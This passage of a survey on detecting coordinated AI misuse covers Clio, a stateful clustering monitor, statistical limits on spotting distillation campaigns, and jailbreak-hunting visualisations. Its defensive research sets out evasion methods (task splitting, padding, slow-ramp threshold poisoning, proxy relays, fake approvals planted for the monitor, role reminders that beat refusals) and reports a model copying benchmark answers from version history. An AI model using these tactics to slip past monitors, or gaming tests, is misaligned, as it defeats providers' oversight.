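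Closeness in meaning is also a poor guide to harm. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary role-play prompts about games and stories, since both ask the model to play a character. Clustering can group related prompts, but someone still has to read a few from each group to find out whether they are an attack.

### Clio, a system for grouping whole conversations

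A provider with millions of conversations a day can't have staff read them all, even when they are grouped into clusters. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's solution, a system of the same name that uses language models to do most of the reading. The system works in four main steps.

1. **Summarise.** A model reads each conversation and writes down features such as the topic or the task that the user wanted done.
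2. **Embed.** Clio computes an embedding of that short description, leaving the conversation itself aside.
3. **Cluster.** K-means groups the descriptions.
4. **Describe.** A model reads a sample from each cluster and gives it a title and summary.

Clio then sorts the clusters into a hierarchy, which analysts can browse as a list or a map. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024.

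Summarising first can remove the wording that distinguishes a campaign. All five chess prompts might be summarised as "asks for advice on a chess move", which would bring Reworded back into its campaign but would also bring in Amateur and every other chess player, because the summary would omit the exact wording of the operator's template.

The standard version of Clio also protects privacy in ways that would hinder an investigation. The models that summarise conversations and describe clusters both leave out identifying details. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. A final model then deletes clusters whose summaries still contain private information. An investigator would therefore miss a large campaign run from three accounts, and could easily miss one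 directed at a single named person.

For safety work, Anthropic switches off the size limits and the final audit, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report three kinds of abuse found this way. One network of accounts generated search-engine keywords on a single topic, though none of its conversations broke the rules individually. Another used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexual role-play. A third group of accounts resold access to Claude. Staff investigated each case before removing the accounts, and Anthropic said it took no automatic action based on clusters alone.

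According to Tamkin and colleagues, several of these attempts used formats that simple text matching would have missed. They do not report how many campaigns Clio missed, so its recall is unknown. They say Clio is unsuited to rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because one conversation can't form a cluster on its own.

Clusters can also expose mistakes in a guard classifier that are hard to notice one conversation at a time. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where the ratings disagreed with the classifier's flags. The classifier had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and it had often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

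Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and a pilot programme opened it to some outside researchers in August 2026. Annamalai and colleagues tested a local copy with artificial medical conversations and found that an attacker who planted conversations could get the summaries to reveal another user's medical history in up to 65% of cases. They argue that Anthropic's audit, which found no way to identify users, didn't cover this kind of attack.

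### Clustering live traffic

Clio analyses conversations after they have happened, so an attacker may already have everything the campaign was meant to obtain by the time an analyst reads the cluster. The stateful monitor built by Brown and colleagues instead groups requests while the user is waiting for an answer. For every request, it takes the following steps.

1. **Score and embed.** An ordinary monitor gives the current conversation a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and the software computes its embedding.
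2. **Route.** The software compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster. If the best match falls below a threshold, the conversation starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest one, whose centre shifts slightly towards it.
3. **Store.** Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious conversations, sorted by score and with exact duplicates removed.
4. **Escalate.** If there is enough evidence, a second language model reads the current conversation together with the most suspicious ones in the cluster, and decides whether to allow or refuse the request.

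The last step runs when the current request is suspicious but not suspicious enough to refuse outright, or when the cluster has accumulated evidence from several sessions. The monitor adds up the cluster's k highest scores and escalates if the sum passes a threshold and at least k earlier conversations each scored above a minimum.

Suppose the forbidden task is split into twelve pieces that each score 0.3. Let k be 5, the minimum score 0.25, and the sum required to exceed 1.4. If all the pieces land in one cluster, the first five scores add up to 1.5, and the second model reads those five pieces together while about half of the task is still unsent. It is instructed to treat matching evidence from different sessions as stronger than repetition within one session, because one persistent user may just be having trouble with a legitimate task.

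The method needs little computation per request because it compares each new request with the existing cluster centres instead of rebuilding the clusters. If the monitor holds 100,000 earlier conversations in 2,000 clusters, this takes 2,000 comparisons. Comparing the request with every stored conversation would take 100,000, and comparing all the conversations with each other would take about 5 billion. In general, for N conversations, M clusters and embeddings of length d, the computation per request falls from about d × N² to d × M, plus a little for sorting. Few requests reach the second model, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

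### How much the stateful monitor improves detection

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 simulated campaigns, in which the attacker split a hacking exercise across accounts. They mixed in harmless conversations from public collections, mostly of coding assistants at work. The ordinary monitor used the same language model.

| Harmless traffic compared with attack traffic | Monitor | Recall (campaigns) | False positive rate (conversations) |
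|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times as much | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times as much | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times as much | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor did better at both sizes. With the larger background, its false positive rate at 85.0% recall was 4.30%, compared with 9.01% for the ordinary monitor. Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, though the gap in these results is around ten points at both sizes.

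False positives are a bigger obstacle to using the monitor. One of the simulated streams had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would interrupt about 400 harmless conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones. Real traffic may contain a much smaller share of attacks. The definition of harmful was also artificial, because it included hacking exercises that many providers would allow. These results are good evidence that combining accounts helps, but they don't show what a provider's false positive rate would be.

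### What two months of attacks revealed

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They sent more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They had far more information than a real attacker would, because a dashboard showed them the suspicion score and cluster of each request.

One of the two weaknesses they found was that changes in vocabulary could scatter one campaign across several neighbouring clusters, so that no single cluster gathered enough evidence for a prompt review. This is the threshold problem that separated Reworded from Original. Brown and colleagues fixed it by assigning each request to a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one.

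The other weakness harmed honest users, because ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory too long and their scores kept counting against later requests. The repaired monitor removes duplicates, ranks the remaining entries by suspicion and passes only the top ones to the second model.

Brown and colleagues designed the monitor for campaigns that split up a task, but it unexpectedly also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which ask for the whole forbidden thing at once. After a refusal, people who write jailbreaks usually change a few phrases and try again, often from a new account. The monitor clusters requests by content, so it can still group these attempts when the user ID changes. The second model then receives a prompt that looks only slightly suspicious by itself together with several earlier versions.

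The measurements support this explanation. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. But six people working on a fixed set of exercises for two months may have reused their wording more than strangers would.

Some of the red team targeted the second model directly by planting text, such as fake approvals, for it to read. The monitor caught 528 of those 644 sessions (82%) and missed the rest even though it had been instructed to treat all such text as untrusted. It also caught all 29 sessions in which someone split a task within one conversation.

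Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the pieces of a task can still hide evidence and complete part of it. Clustering needs some resemblance between requests, and Khilar shows that there are statistical limits to detecting coordinated accounts whose prompts look like those of ordinary users.

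## Finding coordinated accounts from their queries alone

The provider could link the 40 accounts in the chess campaign because they shared six payment cards, three sign-up dates and one template. If an operator leaves no such links, the provider has only the queries and the account that sent each one. Khilar studied this situation after reports of distillation campaigns run through thousands of accounts.

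The task is to decide once a week whether some group of accounts is working for one operator. The test may raise an alarm in at most 1% of weeks without a campaign, and when it does, it should produce a short list of accounts for staff to review. Each colluding account sends about as many queries as a typical honest one, so counting queries per account doesn't distinguish them.

### The traffic and the planted campaigns

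Khilar had no logs from a provider, so planted artificial campaigns in a public record of real chats. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024, *WildChat*) built that record by offering free chatbots, which ran on OpenAI's models, to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

The chatbots required no log-in, so the record has no accounts, and the study treats each hashed IP address as an account. This is a rough substitute, since a university's shared address merges many people and a phone that changes networks looks like several users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 3,099 hashed addresses that probably belonged to shared networks from a larger version of the record, along with their 677,000 conversations. The users may also be unusual, since *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that free access without an account may have attracted people keen to push the model towards prohibited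 content.

The first part of the data has about a million English messages from 98,331 addresses, sent between April 2023 and April 2024. Khilar tested and adjusted every detector on the last 24 weeks of this part, the development weeks. Detectors tend to look better than they are on the data used to tune them, so Khilar then froze all the settings and ran the finished system once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, that had not influenced any design choice.

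In each test, 50 colluding accounts replaced 50 honest ones and together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each. In a plain campaign, they sent problems from MetaMathQA, a public collection of machine-generated maths questions. In a padded campaign, they replaced half of these with prompts from real users. Most tests covered between 64 and 364 accounts, but Khilar planted campaigns only where there were at least 101, so the colluders made up 14–50% of the accounts. At a large provider with 100,000 accounts, 50 colluders would make up 0.05%.

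### How the monitor works

The monitor goes through five steps each week.

1. **Fingerprint each account.** The software computes an embedding of every query and measures it with several hundred random probes, each sensitive to one direction and scale in the space of meanings. It then adds up the results for each account. If an account keeps returning to one topic, its results reinforce each other, and if it wanders between topics, they mostly cancel.
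2. **Compare with past traffic.** From each fingerprint, the software subtracts what the same number of ordinary queries from the previous four weeks would have produced. It rescales the remainder so that a topic doesn't count as suspicious just because many people ask about it.
3. **Look for accounts that move together.** The software multiplies the fingerprints of every two accounts. The product is large if both depart from normal traffic in the same direction. From the table of products, it calculates the strongest shared pattern (the top eigenvector) and picks out the accounts that contribute most to it.
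4. **Score the group.** The score compares how tightly the group's queries cluster at a coarse scale, which reflects topics, with how tightly they cluster at a fine scale, which reflects near-copies. A group scores high if it concentrates on a topic without repeating itself much.
5. **Apply a threshold.** The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds 99% of the scores that the same procedure gave in past weeks.

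The last step, setting thresholds, caused the most trouble. Thresholds that Khilar set once, using early weeks, triggered false alarms in 12% of later weeks that had no campaign. The textbook alternative, shuffling accounts or queries to see what scores arise by chance, sets the threshold too low because it breaks up the study groups and office teams that the test must not flag. Using whole past weeks, each compared with the weeks before it, worked better.

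Padding defeated the first version of the third step because mixing in ordinary prompts shortens the colluders' fingerprints. Suppose three colluders each have a fingerprint of length 4 pointing towards maths, and one honest student who asks only about chemistry has a fingerprint of length 6 pointing towards chemistry. The monitor picks the pattern with the largest sum of squared lengths, so it picks the colluders, who score 3 × 16 = 48 against the student's 36. If the colluders fill half of their traffic with ordinary prompts, their fingerprints shrink to length 2 and their score falls to 3 × 4 = 12, so the monitor picks the student.

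The padding halved the length of the colluders' fingerprints but did not change their direction. Khilar's fix, called hollowing, also removes the week's common drift, scales every fingerprint to length 1 and deletes each account's product with itself. The chemistry student, who resembles nobody else, then contributes nothing, while the three colluders still match each other perfectly. A third version, multi-outlier selection, scores up to 20 patterns from the hollowed table, not just the strongest, and keeps the highest score.

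### Benign coordination

Honest people also act in groups, which Khilar calls benign coordination, so some group of accounts will stand out every week whether or not there is a campaign. Khilar builds the study around this problem, treating a campaign as detectable only if it stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week. The provider can measure this threshold on its own traffic, even if it has never seen an attack.

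The threshold for flagging coordination changes over time because honest accounts are more coordinated in some periods than in others. One measure of this is the strength of the top pattern in the hollowed table, divided by its strength after shuffling the queries between accounts. A value of 1 would mean that honest accounts are no more coordinated than expected by chance. In two stretches of the same public record, the value was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the untouched weeks.

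If a harmless group behaves exactly like the campaign, no cleverness in the detector helps. The study states this as a bound:

power ≤ α / π

Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm in a week with a campaign, so it is the same as recall measured per week. α is the highest false positive rate the provider accepts, here 1% of weeks without a campaign. π is the probability that a week contains a harmless group whose queries follow the same statistical pattern as the campaign's.

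A week with the campaign looks the same as a week with the harmless group, so the test raises an alarm equally often in both. Weeks with the harmless group make up a share π of all harmless weeks. If the test raised an alarm in more than α / π of the weeks with the harmless group, these alarms alone would push the false positive rate above α. Suppose chess schools run an exercise indistinguishable from the operator's campaign in one harmless week out of five. Then π is 0.2, and a test with a 1% false positive rate can catch the campaign in at most 5% of the weeks when the campaign runs. If such an exercise happens in one harmless week out of a thousand, α / π is 10, so the bound doesn't limit the detection rate.

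Most campaigns differ at least slightly from honest traffic, so a provider can detect them by accumulating evidence over time. On average, the best possible test needs about ln(1/α) / D weeks, where D measures how much a campaign changes the weekly scores. For α = 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so a campaign with D = 1 would take about five weeks to detect. An operator who reduced D to 0.25 by imitating honest users would delay detection to about 18 weeks.

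### The square-root law

How much could an operator get away with against an ideal monitor? Suppose the monitor already knows which accounts to watch and only has to decide whether they send too many useful queries, meaning queries on the subject that the operator wants to copy. Honest users send some of these too. The number that the operator can add without standing out is about

√(2 × p × (1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

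where p is the share of useful queries in honest traffic and n is the number of queries the accounts send. In the WildChat data, 1.48% of honest queries fell in the region of maths that the campaigns targeted. At 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, n is 19,680.

1. Honest accounts would send 0.0148 × 19,680 ≈ 291 useful queries anyway.
2. 2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 ≈ 574.
3. 574 × ln(100) ≈ 574 × 4.605 ≈ 2,643.
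4. The square root of 2,643 is about 51.

The operator can hide about 51 extra useful queries in three months of traffic, which is three times the standard deviation of about 17 by which the number of useful queries varies by chance. Chance variation grows with the square root of the traffic, so an operator who sends four times as many queries can hide only twice as many useful ones. The same law applies to hidden radio messages. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* that a sender who uses a noisy channel n times can conceal a number of bits that grows only with the square root of n.

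Real monitors don't know which accounts to watch, so the figure of 51 makes the defence look stronger than it is. Khilar also calculated the limit for a monitor that can see what type of user each account resembles but not which accounts collude. This limit applies to accounts that pose as maths users and is about 14 among 100,000 over twelve weeks. It is low because only 0.25% of honest accounts in the data counted as maths users, and a more popular subject would let more accounts hide.

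### Results on the untouched weeks

The table shows how often each version of the monitor raised an alarm in the 17 untouched weeks, in groups of 64 to 252 accounts. The last two rows cover harmless teams running a standard maths test on the model.

| | First version | Hollowed | Multi-outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plain campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
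| Half-padded campaign | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Hardest campaign to detect | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless test from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless test from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

All three versions caught most plain campaigns. In the development weeks, monitors that judged accounts one at a time had caught almost none. The false positive rate was about twice the intended 1%, but this estimate is imprecise because all the false alarms came from two or three of the 17 weeks.

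Only the hollowed version still caught padded campaigns. It caught 50–57% of them in these groups, depending on which prompts the campaign drew. That rate rose to 89% with a different embedding model and to 96% when the monitor covered a whole week's population of 260 to 469 accounts. Multi-outlier selection had caught 36–42% of padded campaigns in the development weeks but caught none here, which is a good reason to keep some data untouched. Khilar is unusually open about such failures, reporting that 74 of 184 predictions written down before the experiments were wrong.

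An alarm identifies only some of the accounts in a campaign. In the development weeks, 94–100% of the accounts that the first version flagged were colluders, but they made up only 12–31% of the colluders present. Staff would get a few accounts that are very likely colluders, while most of the operator's accounts would stay active.

The chance of a false alarm also accumulates from week to week. With a 2% chance each week, a provider that never faced a campaign would have about a one in four chance of at least one false alarm within 16 weeks, and Khilar measured roughly that. A stricter method adds up evidence over time and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, but it took about three weeks to catch even plain campaigns.

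An earlier detector has much better reported results. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) compares the embeddings of a whole batch of 1,500 queries with those of past harmless traffic, without considering which accounts sent the queries. It reports a false positive rate of 0.3%. The detector caught every batch in which at least a quarter of the queries were attacks, 93.7% of batches in which a tenth were attacks, and 59.0% of batches in which a twentieth were.

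When Khilar ran a version of this method on the WildChat development weeks, it caught 60% of plain campaigns and had a false alarm rate of 11.6%, against an intended 1%. The extra false alarms were probably caused by drift in ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues drew their harmless reference and test queries from the same collections, so the two sets were very similar. WildChat traffic changed from week to week, and the method detects any change in the mix of topics.

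### What covert campaigns gave up

Evading the monitor is of little use to an operator who doesn't learn much from the model. To measure how much an operator would learn, Khilar trained a small model, with 360 million parameters, on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Before this training, the small model could solve only 3.5% of the problems.

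| Campaign of 3,000 queries | Gain in percentage points | Share of the plain campaign's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.4 | 100% |
| Half-padded | 7.6 | 73% |
| Maths problems rewritten in users' style | 4.4 | 42% |
| Hardest to detect | 2.2 | 21% |

The hardest campaign to detect consists of real users' prompts, with more maths among them than usual. This campaign and the rewritten one both evaded every detector, but the small model learned at least 58% less from each than it would have from a plain campaign. Their operators ran short of prompts that were both useful and convincing. Of 5,000 rewritten problems, only 395 passed a classifier trained to tell them from real users' messages.

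This experiment was narrow, with one small model, one set of problems and two training runs for each campaign. The answers came from existing datasets and old chat logs instead of a live model. On 400 test problems, the 4.4-point gain is about 18 more correct answers and the 2.2-point gain is about nine. The model that rewrote the prompts had only 1.5 billion parameters. A current frontier model would probably imitate users far better, which might end the shortage of convincing prompts.

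How much an operator loses by hiding also depends on what the small model can already do. A different small model, which solved about a third of the problems before training, gained 9.8 points from 100 maths queries and no more from 900, so padding did not measurably reduce its gain. It seems to have learned mainly how to format its answers.

Even quick detection comes late for a target this small. The monitor typically caught the plain campaign at the end of the first week, when the operator already had 1,640 answers, enough to raise the small model's score by 8.8 points.

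### Rare colluders and harmless look-alikes

Most of the detection rates above come from groups in which more than 10% of accounts were colluders. When colluders made up 2.5% of accounts or less, no version of the monitor combined an acceptable false positive rate with useful recall. Large providers would face a share far below 2.5%, so the result is negative for them.

Evidence of a campaign remains in a larger population, but it is harder to find. Khilar pooled accounts from across the year into populations of up to 10,000 and kept the campaign the same size. When the software received the true list of colluders, their score exceeded the threshold every time. Without that list, the first version caught every campaign at 20% of the population but none at 0.5%, because groups of honest users produced stronger patterns. Multi-outlier selection found 93–100% of plain campaigns in these populations,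 but only with a threshold set in hindsight. The best threshold that a provider could have set in advance gave a 5% false positive rate. Splitting the population into small groups doesn't help either, since each group may then contain only one colluder, with no other colluder to match.

Harmless evaluation teams cause false positives at any scale. A company that compares models before buying one may run the same maths test from ten accounts, and the monitor flagged such teams as often as distillers. Khilar had designed the score to recognise machine-generated questions with the duplicates removed, but in the development weeks it caught 94% of campaigns that used human-written questions and only 79% of those that used generated ones. The monitor detects a group that has moved to an unusual topic, but the queries don't show why it moved.

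Social media researchers face the same difficulty. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) cites studies of election debates in which ordinary political participation appeared alongside suspicious groups, and notes that comparison with suitable controls can change whether behavior is judged to be coordinated. Its method shuffles the links between accounts and the items they share to estimate how much similarity arises by chance. Khilar's experience with shuffled chat traffic suggests that such a baseline could make harmless groups look suspicious.

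### Thresholds corrupted by a slow ramp

The monitor bases its idea of normal traffic on recent weeks, so a campaign that grows slowly becomes part of that baseline. Khilar tested a campaign that grew steadily over the eight weeks before the test. On the untouched weeks, detection at full volume fell from 98% to 32% for the hollowed version, from 80% to 2% for the first version, and from 89% to 0% for multi-outlier selection. Khilar considers gradual growth the most serious threat to all of them.

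Even when the monitor has a long history of scores, a few recorded during the campaign can determine its threshold. Suppose it has stored 1,000 past scores and sets the threshold so that ten of them lie above it. If the eleven highest scores come from weeks when the campaign was already running, the threshold equals the lowest of those eleven, and the other 989 scores don't affect it.

Contaminated reference data can also cause false alarms. When Liu and colleagues mixed enough attack queries into their harmless reference data to make up 5% of it, the false positive rate rose from 1.1% to 62.7%, because clean traffic now looked abnormal. Recall on batches with the same 5% share of attacks fell from 59.7% to 0.3%.

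A partial remedy is to keep a frozen copy of old reference data alongside the current data and check how far the thresholds have moved. In the development weeks, a frozen reference raised detection of the slow campaign from 12% to 44%, but with a false positive rate of 5.2%. Frozen data also goes out of date, and keeping it conflicts with short retention periods.

### Relayed requests

Khilar's covert operators had trouble finding realistic prompts, but a proxy network that resells access to the model gets them from its customers. If the network forwards their requests unchanged and keeps the answers for training, its queries are those of real users and π is close to 1. Under the bound, a test can then do little better than raise alarms at random.

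Relayed traffic may not match ordinary traffic. A relay might mix several customers' conversations in one account, which would make that account's topics change abruptly, or it might forward only the requests worth learning from. Khilar did not simulate relays and calls this the most important missing experiment.

### Extending a group that is already known

The monitor is more useful once other evidence has exposed some of a campaign's accounts. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000, software that started with 30% of the colluders and added the 50 accounts most similar to them in the hollowed table recovered 96–100% of all the colluders. This test also used thresholds chosen in hindsight and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size. But it suggests that a provider could identify a few accounts through a shared payment card, then use their queries to find the others.

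Request times can also reveal coordinated accounts. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, studies the software that decides which account sends each request. If eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, the accounts take turns in a way that independent users don't. No more than eight accounts are normally busy at once, and when one stops, another soon starts.

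Khilar planted simulated campaigns in a public log from Chutes, a service that runs models for many customers. Given a fifth of a group's accounts, the method needed 20 minutes of traffic to rank the group's other accounts among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts. For four common ways of dividing requests among a group's accounts, a randomly chosen member of the group ranked above a randomly chosen outsider at least 94% of the time.

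One of those four groups stood for a legitimate company that spreads its work over ten keys, and it looked exactly like a campaign. The log also contained a real case of shared software. In a single hour, 46 accounts each started between 189 and 192 requests, which is far too even a split for chance. They were almost certainly taking turns from one list, but the log doesn't show who ran them or whether they were doing anything wrong. Khilar also proves that some ways of assigning accounts leave no trace in the timing.

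### Randomised throttling as a test for coordination

All these methods rely on passively observing traffic. A provider can also experiment by slowing down a suspected group of accounts at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. Khilar's version has four steps.

1. Choose the suspected group, a separate set of accounts to watch, and twelve one-week blocks.
2. For each week, toss a coin to decide whether to throttle the suspected group, making sure that at least one week is throttled and one is not. This leaves 2¹² − 2 = 4,094 possible schedules.
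3. Measure how much more the watched accounts send on the campaign's topic in throttled weeks, or in the weeks just after.
4. Repeat the calculation for all 4,094 schedules and count how many give a difference at least as large as the real one.

Suppose the watched accounts send 900 chess queries in an average throttled week and 500 in an average unthrottled one, a difference of 400. If only 20 of the 4,094 schedules give a difference that large, the probability of getting it by chance is 20 ÷ 4,094, or about 0.5%. The calculation needs no history of normal traffic, so drift or a slow ramp can't distort it, and the operator can't influence the coin tosses that set the schedule.

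In simulations on the WildChat data, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to unflagged accounts, provided the suspected group held about half of the colluders. Campaigns that didn't move their work lost 40% of their volume. In 120 runs without a campaign, the test raised one false alarm at the 1% level.

The throttling experiment takes twelve weeks, and the campaign continues at reduced speed throughout. At the accuracy Khilar measured in populations of 5,000 accounts or more, the provider would throttle about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected. The test also flags a harmless team that shares a queue of work and switches accounts when one slows down, in 82–98% of runs. Only the provider can find out how many customers work that way.

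Khilar's timing study applies the same principle over a much shorter period. The provider delays the end of randomly chosen answers by 150 milliseconds and checks whether the next request from another account also arrives late. Within about 40 minutes, this linked accounts that shared software, and it added an average of only 76 milliseconds per answer. But an operator can easily defeat it, and a company that shares its keys between programs triggers it just as a campaign does.

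## Showing attack traffic to analysts

Clustering and coordination tests flag suspicious groups, and an analyst then has to decide which are attacks. Nobody can read 2,000 chess prompts a day, so software condenses them into several kinds of display, each suited to a different question.

| Display | Question it answers | The chess campaign | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | When did this begin or change? | Requests climb from almost none to 2,000 a day | Why the line moved |
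| Embedding map | What resembles what? | One dense patch of similar prompts | Who sent them |
| Account graph | Who is connected? | Lines join 40 accounts to six payment cards | What they asked for |
| Session view | What did this user attempt? | The same template with position after position | The other 39 accounts |

A timeline needs to show the total number of requests as well as the number flagged, since flags can double just because traffic has. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a public website that graphs how often AI services flag prompts derived from Wikipedia pages. Clicking on a category opens a table with both counts. A provider's timeline should also mark the dates of classifier updates, which can make the number of flags jump even without an attack.

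In an account graph, a line connects an account to an indicator it used, such as a card or an address. Drawing software usually places the points for legibility, so the distance between them means little. A very common indicator, such as a university's network address, may join thousands of students' accounts into a star that looks like a very large attack campaign. Hiding every indicator shared by more than, say, 500 accounts removes the star, but it could also hide a proxy network.

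A session view shows one user's requests in order, with the refusals marked. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends watching for rewordings of refused prompts and for rapid shifts in intent, such as a move from harmless questions to running code or reading sensitive data.

### JailbreakHunter

*JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines a map with a session view to search stored conversations for unreported jailbreaks. The tool compares conversations with 666 jailbreaks that earlier researchers collected from public social platforms. An analyst works through four panels.

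1. **Filter panel.** The analyst chooses a model, a language, a category of harm and a number of turns. The tool turns these choices into Python code that the analyst can edit, and reports how many conversations remain.
2. **Group view.** The software computes one embedding from all the user's messages in a conversation. It then draws a map of the filtered conversations and the 666 reported jailbreaks, with keywords over the crowded areas. Drawing a rectangle brings up counts, the 50 most frequent words and a list of conversations.
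3. **Conversation view.** Each turn has a row showing whether OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the message or the answer. A bar shows how similar the message is to the closest reported jailbreak.
4. **Turn view.** The five most similar reported jailbreaks appear with the message, and the tool highlights shared words or passages.

The tool labels a conversation a successful attack if the moderation tool flagged any of the model's answers. The border of each map tile changes from green to red as the share of successful attacks rises.

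In the first case study, the head of an AI laboratory filtered LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of a million conversations, down to 399 flagged English conversations with GPT-4. One red-bordered tile had keywords about mature content, and 25 of the 28 conversations in that area counted as successful attacks. In one of them, the user's second message set up a sexual story that opened with a content warning, and the moderation tool flagged the answers from the sixth turn on. The turn view showed no long passage shared with any reported jailbreak, so the expert judged that the prompt should be added to the collection of reported jailbreaks as a new type. An internet search then turned up an earlier paper that had documented it.

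In the second study, a jailbreak researcher looked for attacks that worked after an initial refusal. A filter kept the 503 WildChat conversations that had a short first answer containing a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" and a flagged answer later. In one conversation, the bars for turns 1, 2 and 11 were the same length, which suggested that the user had reused one prompt. The model had refused it the first time and complied the second. In another, the user overcame refusals by reminding the model of the character it was supposed to play.

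All nine experts who tried the tool found jailbreaks with it. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 6.33 for ease of spotting suspicious conversations, but 4.89 for ease of understanding what a group of conversations had in common. It scored 68.7 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which is about average for software.

This is reasonable evidence that specialists can find jailbreaks with the tool. Jin and colleagues didn't compare it with a keyword search, so we don't know whether it helps specialists find more jailbreaks or find them faster. They also didn't count the jailbreaks that the experts missed. Two of the nine experts had helped to specify the tool, and all nine were researchers working on public data. Jin and colleagues call for a larger evaluation in practical settings.

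Both case studies also started from moderation flags, so a jailbreak whose harmful answer went unflagged would not appear on the map. The filters also distort the success rates. All 503 conversations in the second study count as successes because the filter required a flagged answer. The tool doesn't display accounts, so the 28 conversations in the first study could have come from anywhere between one and 28 people.

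### Newer tools

Several related tools serve other purposes. *AdversaFlow* (2024) helps people test a model before attackers do by displaying a map of prompts beside the model's performance figures. *NeuroBreak* (2025) looks for jailbreak mechanisms inside the model. Docent and Inspect Scout search transcripts for behaviour the investigator can already describe.

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, addressed the case where the investigator doesn't yet know what to look for. Their tool summarises each action taken by an AI agent, places the summaries on a map and colours the map by how much one group of agents differs from the others:

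difference at a point = density of this group − average density of the other groups

Suppose 6% of one model's actions fall in a small area, compared with 1% of other models' actions. The area turns red, and a person clicks on a few points to read what happened there.

On the Commit0 benchmark, a red area showed that one model had copied answers from the project's version history. After the maintainers closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In another test, clear cases of cheating made up 1.1% of the actions. A reviewer following the tool's suggested order would reach the first case after about four actions, compared with 91 in random order. Without the comparison between groups, it took 62, so most of the benefit in this test came from that comparison.

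A provider could probably use the same colouring to compare this week's prompts with last month's, or new accounts with old ones. A campaign that ran steadily through both periods would stay uncoloured. Zhong and colleagues tested the colouring only on agents taking benchmarks, and they warn that misbehaviour in very few transcripts may not form a visible cluster.

Brown and colleagues gave their red team a live view of sessions in the browser. Besides the suspicion scores and clusters, it showed several users' sessions side by side, how similar each request was to the nearest cluster, and whether the monitor would block it. Red-teamers could rename a file, resend the request and see whether it landed in the same cluster. They could also see whether the model had refused a request or the monitor had blocked it. An analyst would want the same details, but nobody tested the display on analysts,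 and an attacker with access to it could use it to learn how to evade the monitor.

Brown and colleagues also published a map of the exercise. Each small dot is a single request, coloured by which of four strategies the attacker used. Each large outlined point is a cluster in which more than 80% of the transcripts belong to one strategy. Mixed clusters get no large point, so the strategies look more separate than they were. The team named the four strategies only in discussions after the exercise, so an analyst watching live traffic would not have these colours.

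### How maps mislead

An embedding may have thousands of dimensions (3,072 in Hodoscope), so plotting embeddings in two dimensions has to distort some of the distances between them. Even four points that are all the same distance from one another can't be drawn that way on a sheet of paper. The two most popular methods for making these plots are UMAP, which JailbreakHunter uses, and t-SNE, which Hodoscope uses. Both are designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close, but they lose much of the information about other distances.

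*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis tools and found that many used these maps for the wrong tasks. The maps are suitable for finding neighbours and clusters, but not for judging how far apart two clusters are or how tightly packed each one is. The chess campaign's near-identical prompts might therefore cover as much of the screen as a real chess club's varied questions.

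Sources differ on what analysts can infer from the distance between points in a low-dimensional plot. According to *Ptolemy* (2026), an analyst can conclude that two distant points are unrelated, but never that they are twice as unrelated as another pair. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a 2025 review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, warns that distances between clusters do not indicate distances in the original data. The review's stricter rule is safer for an analyst who is about to suspend accounts.

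A clear gap between two clusters can also be an illusion. t-SNE begins by working out how much of point i's attention goes to each neighbour j:

share = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) ÷ Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

Here d is the distance between two points in the full embedding, and σᵢ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the shares, and therefore the map, stay the same.

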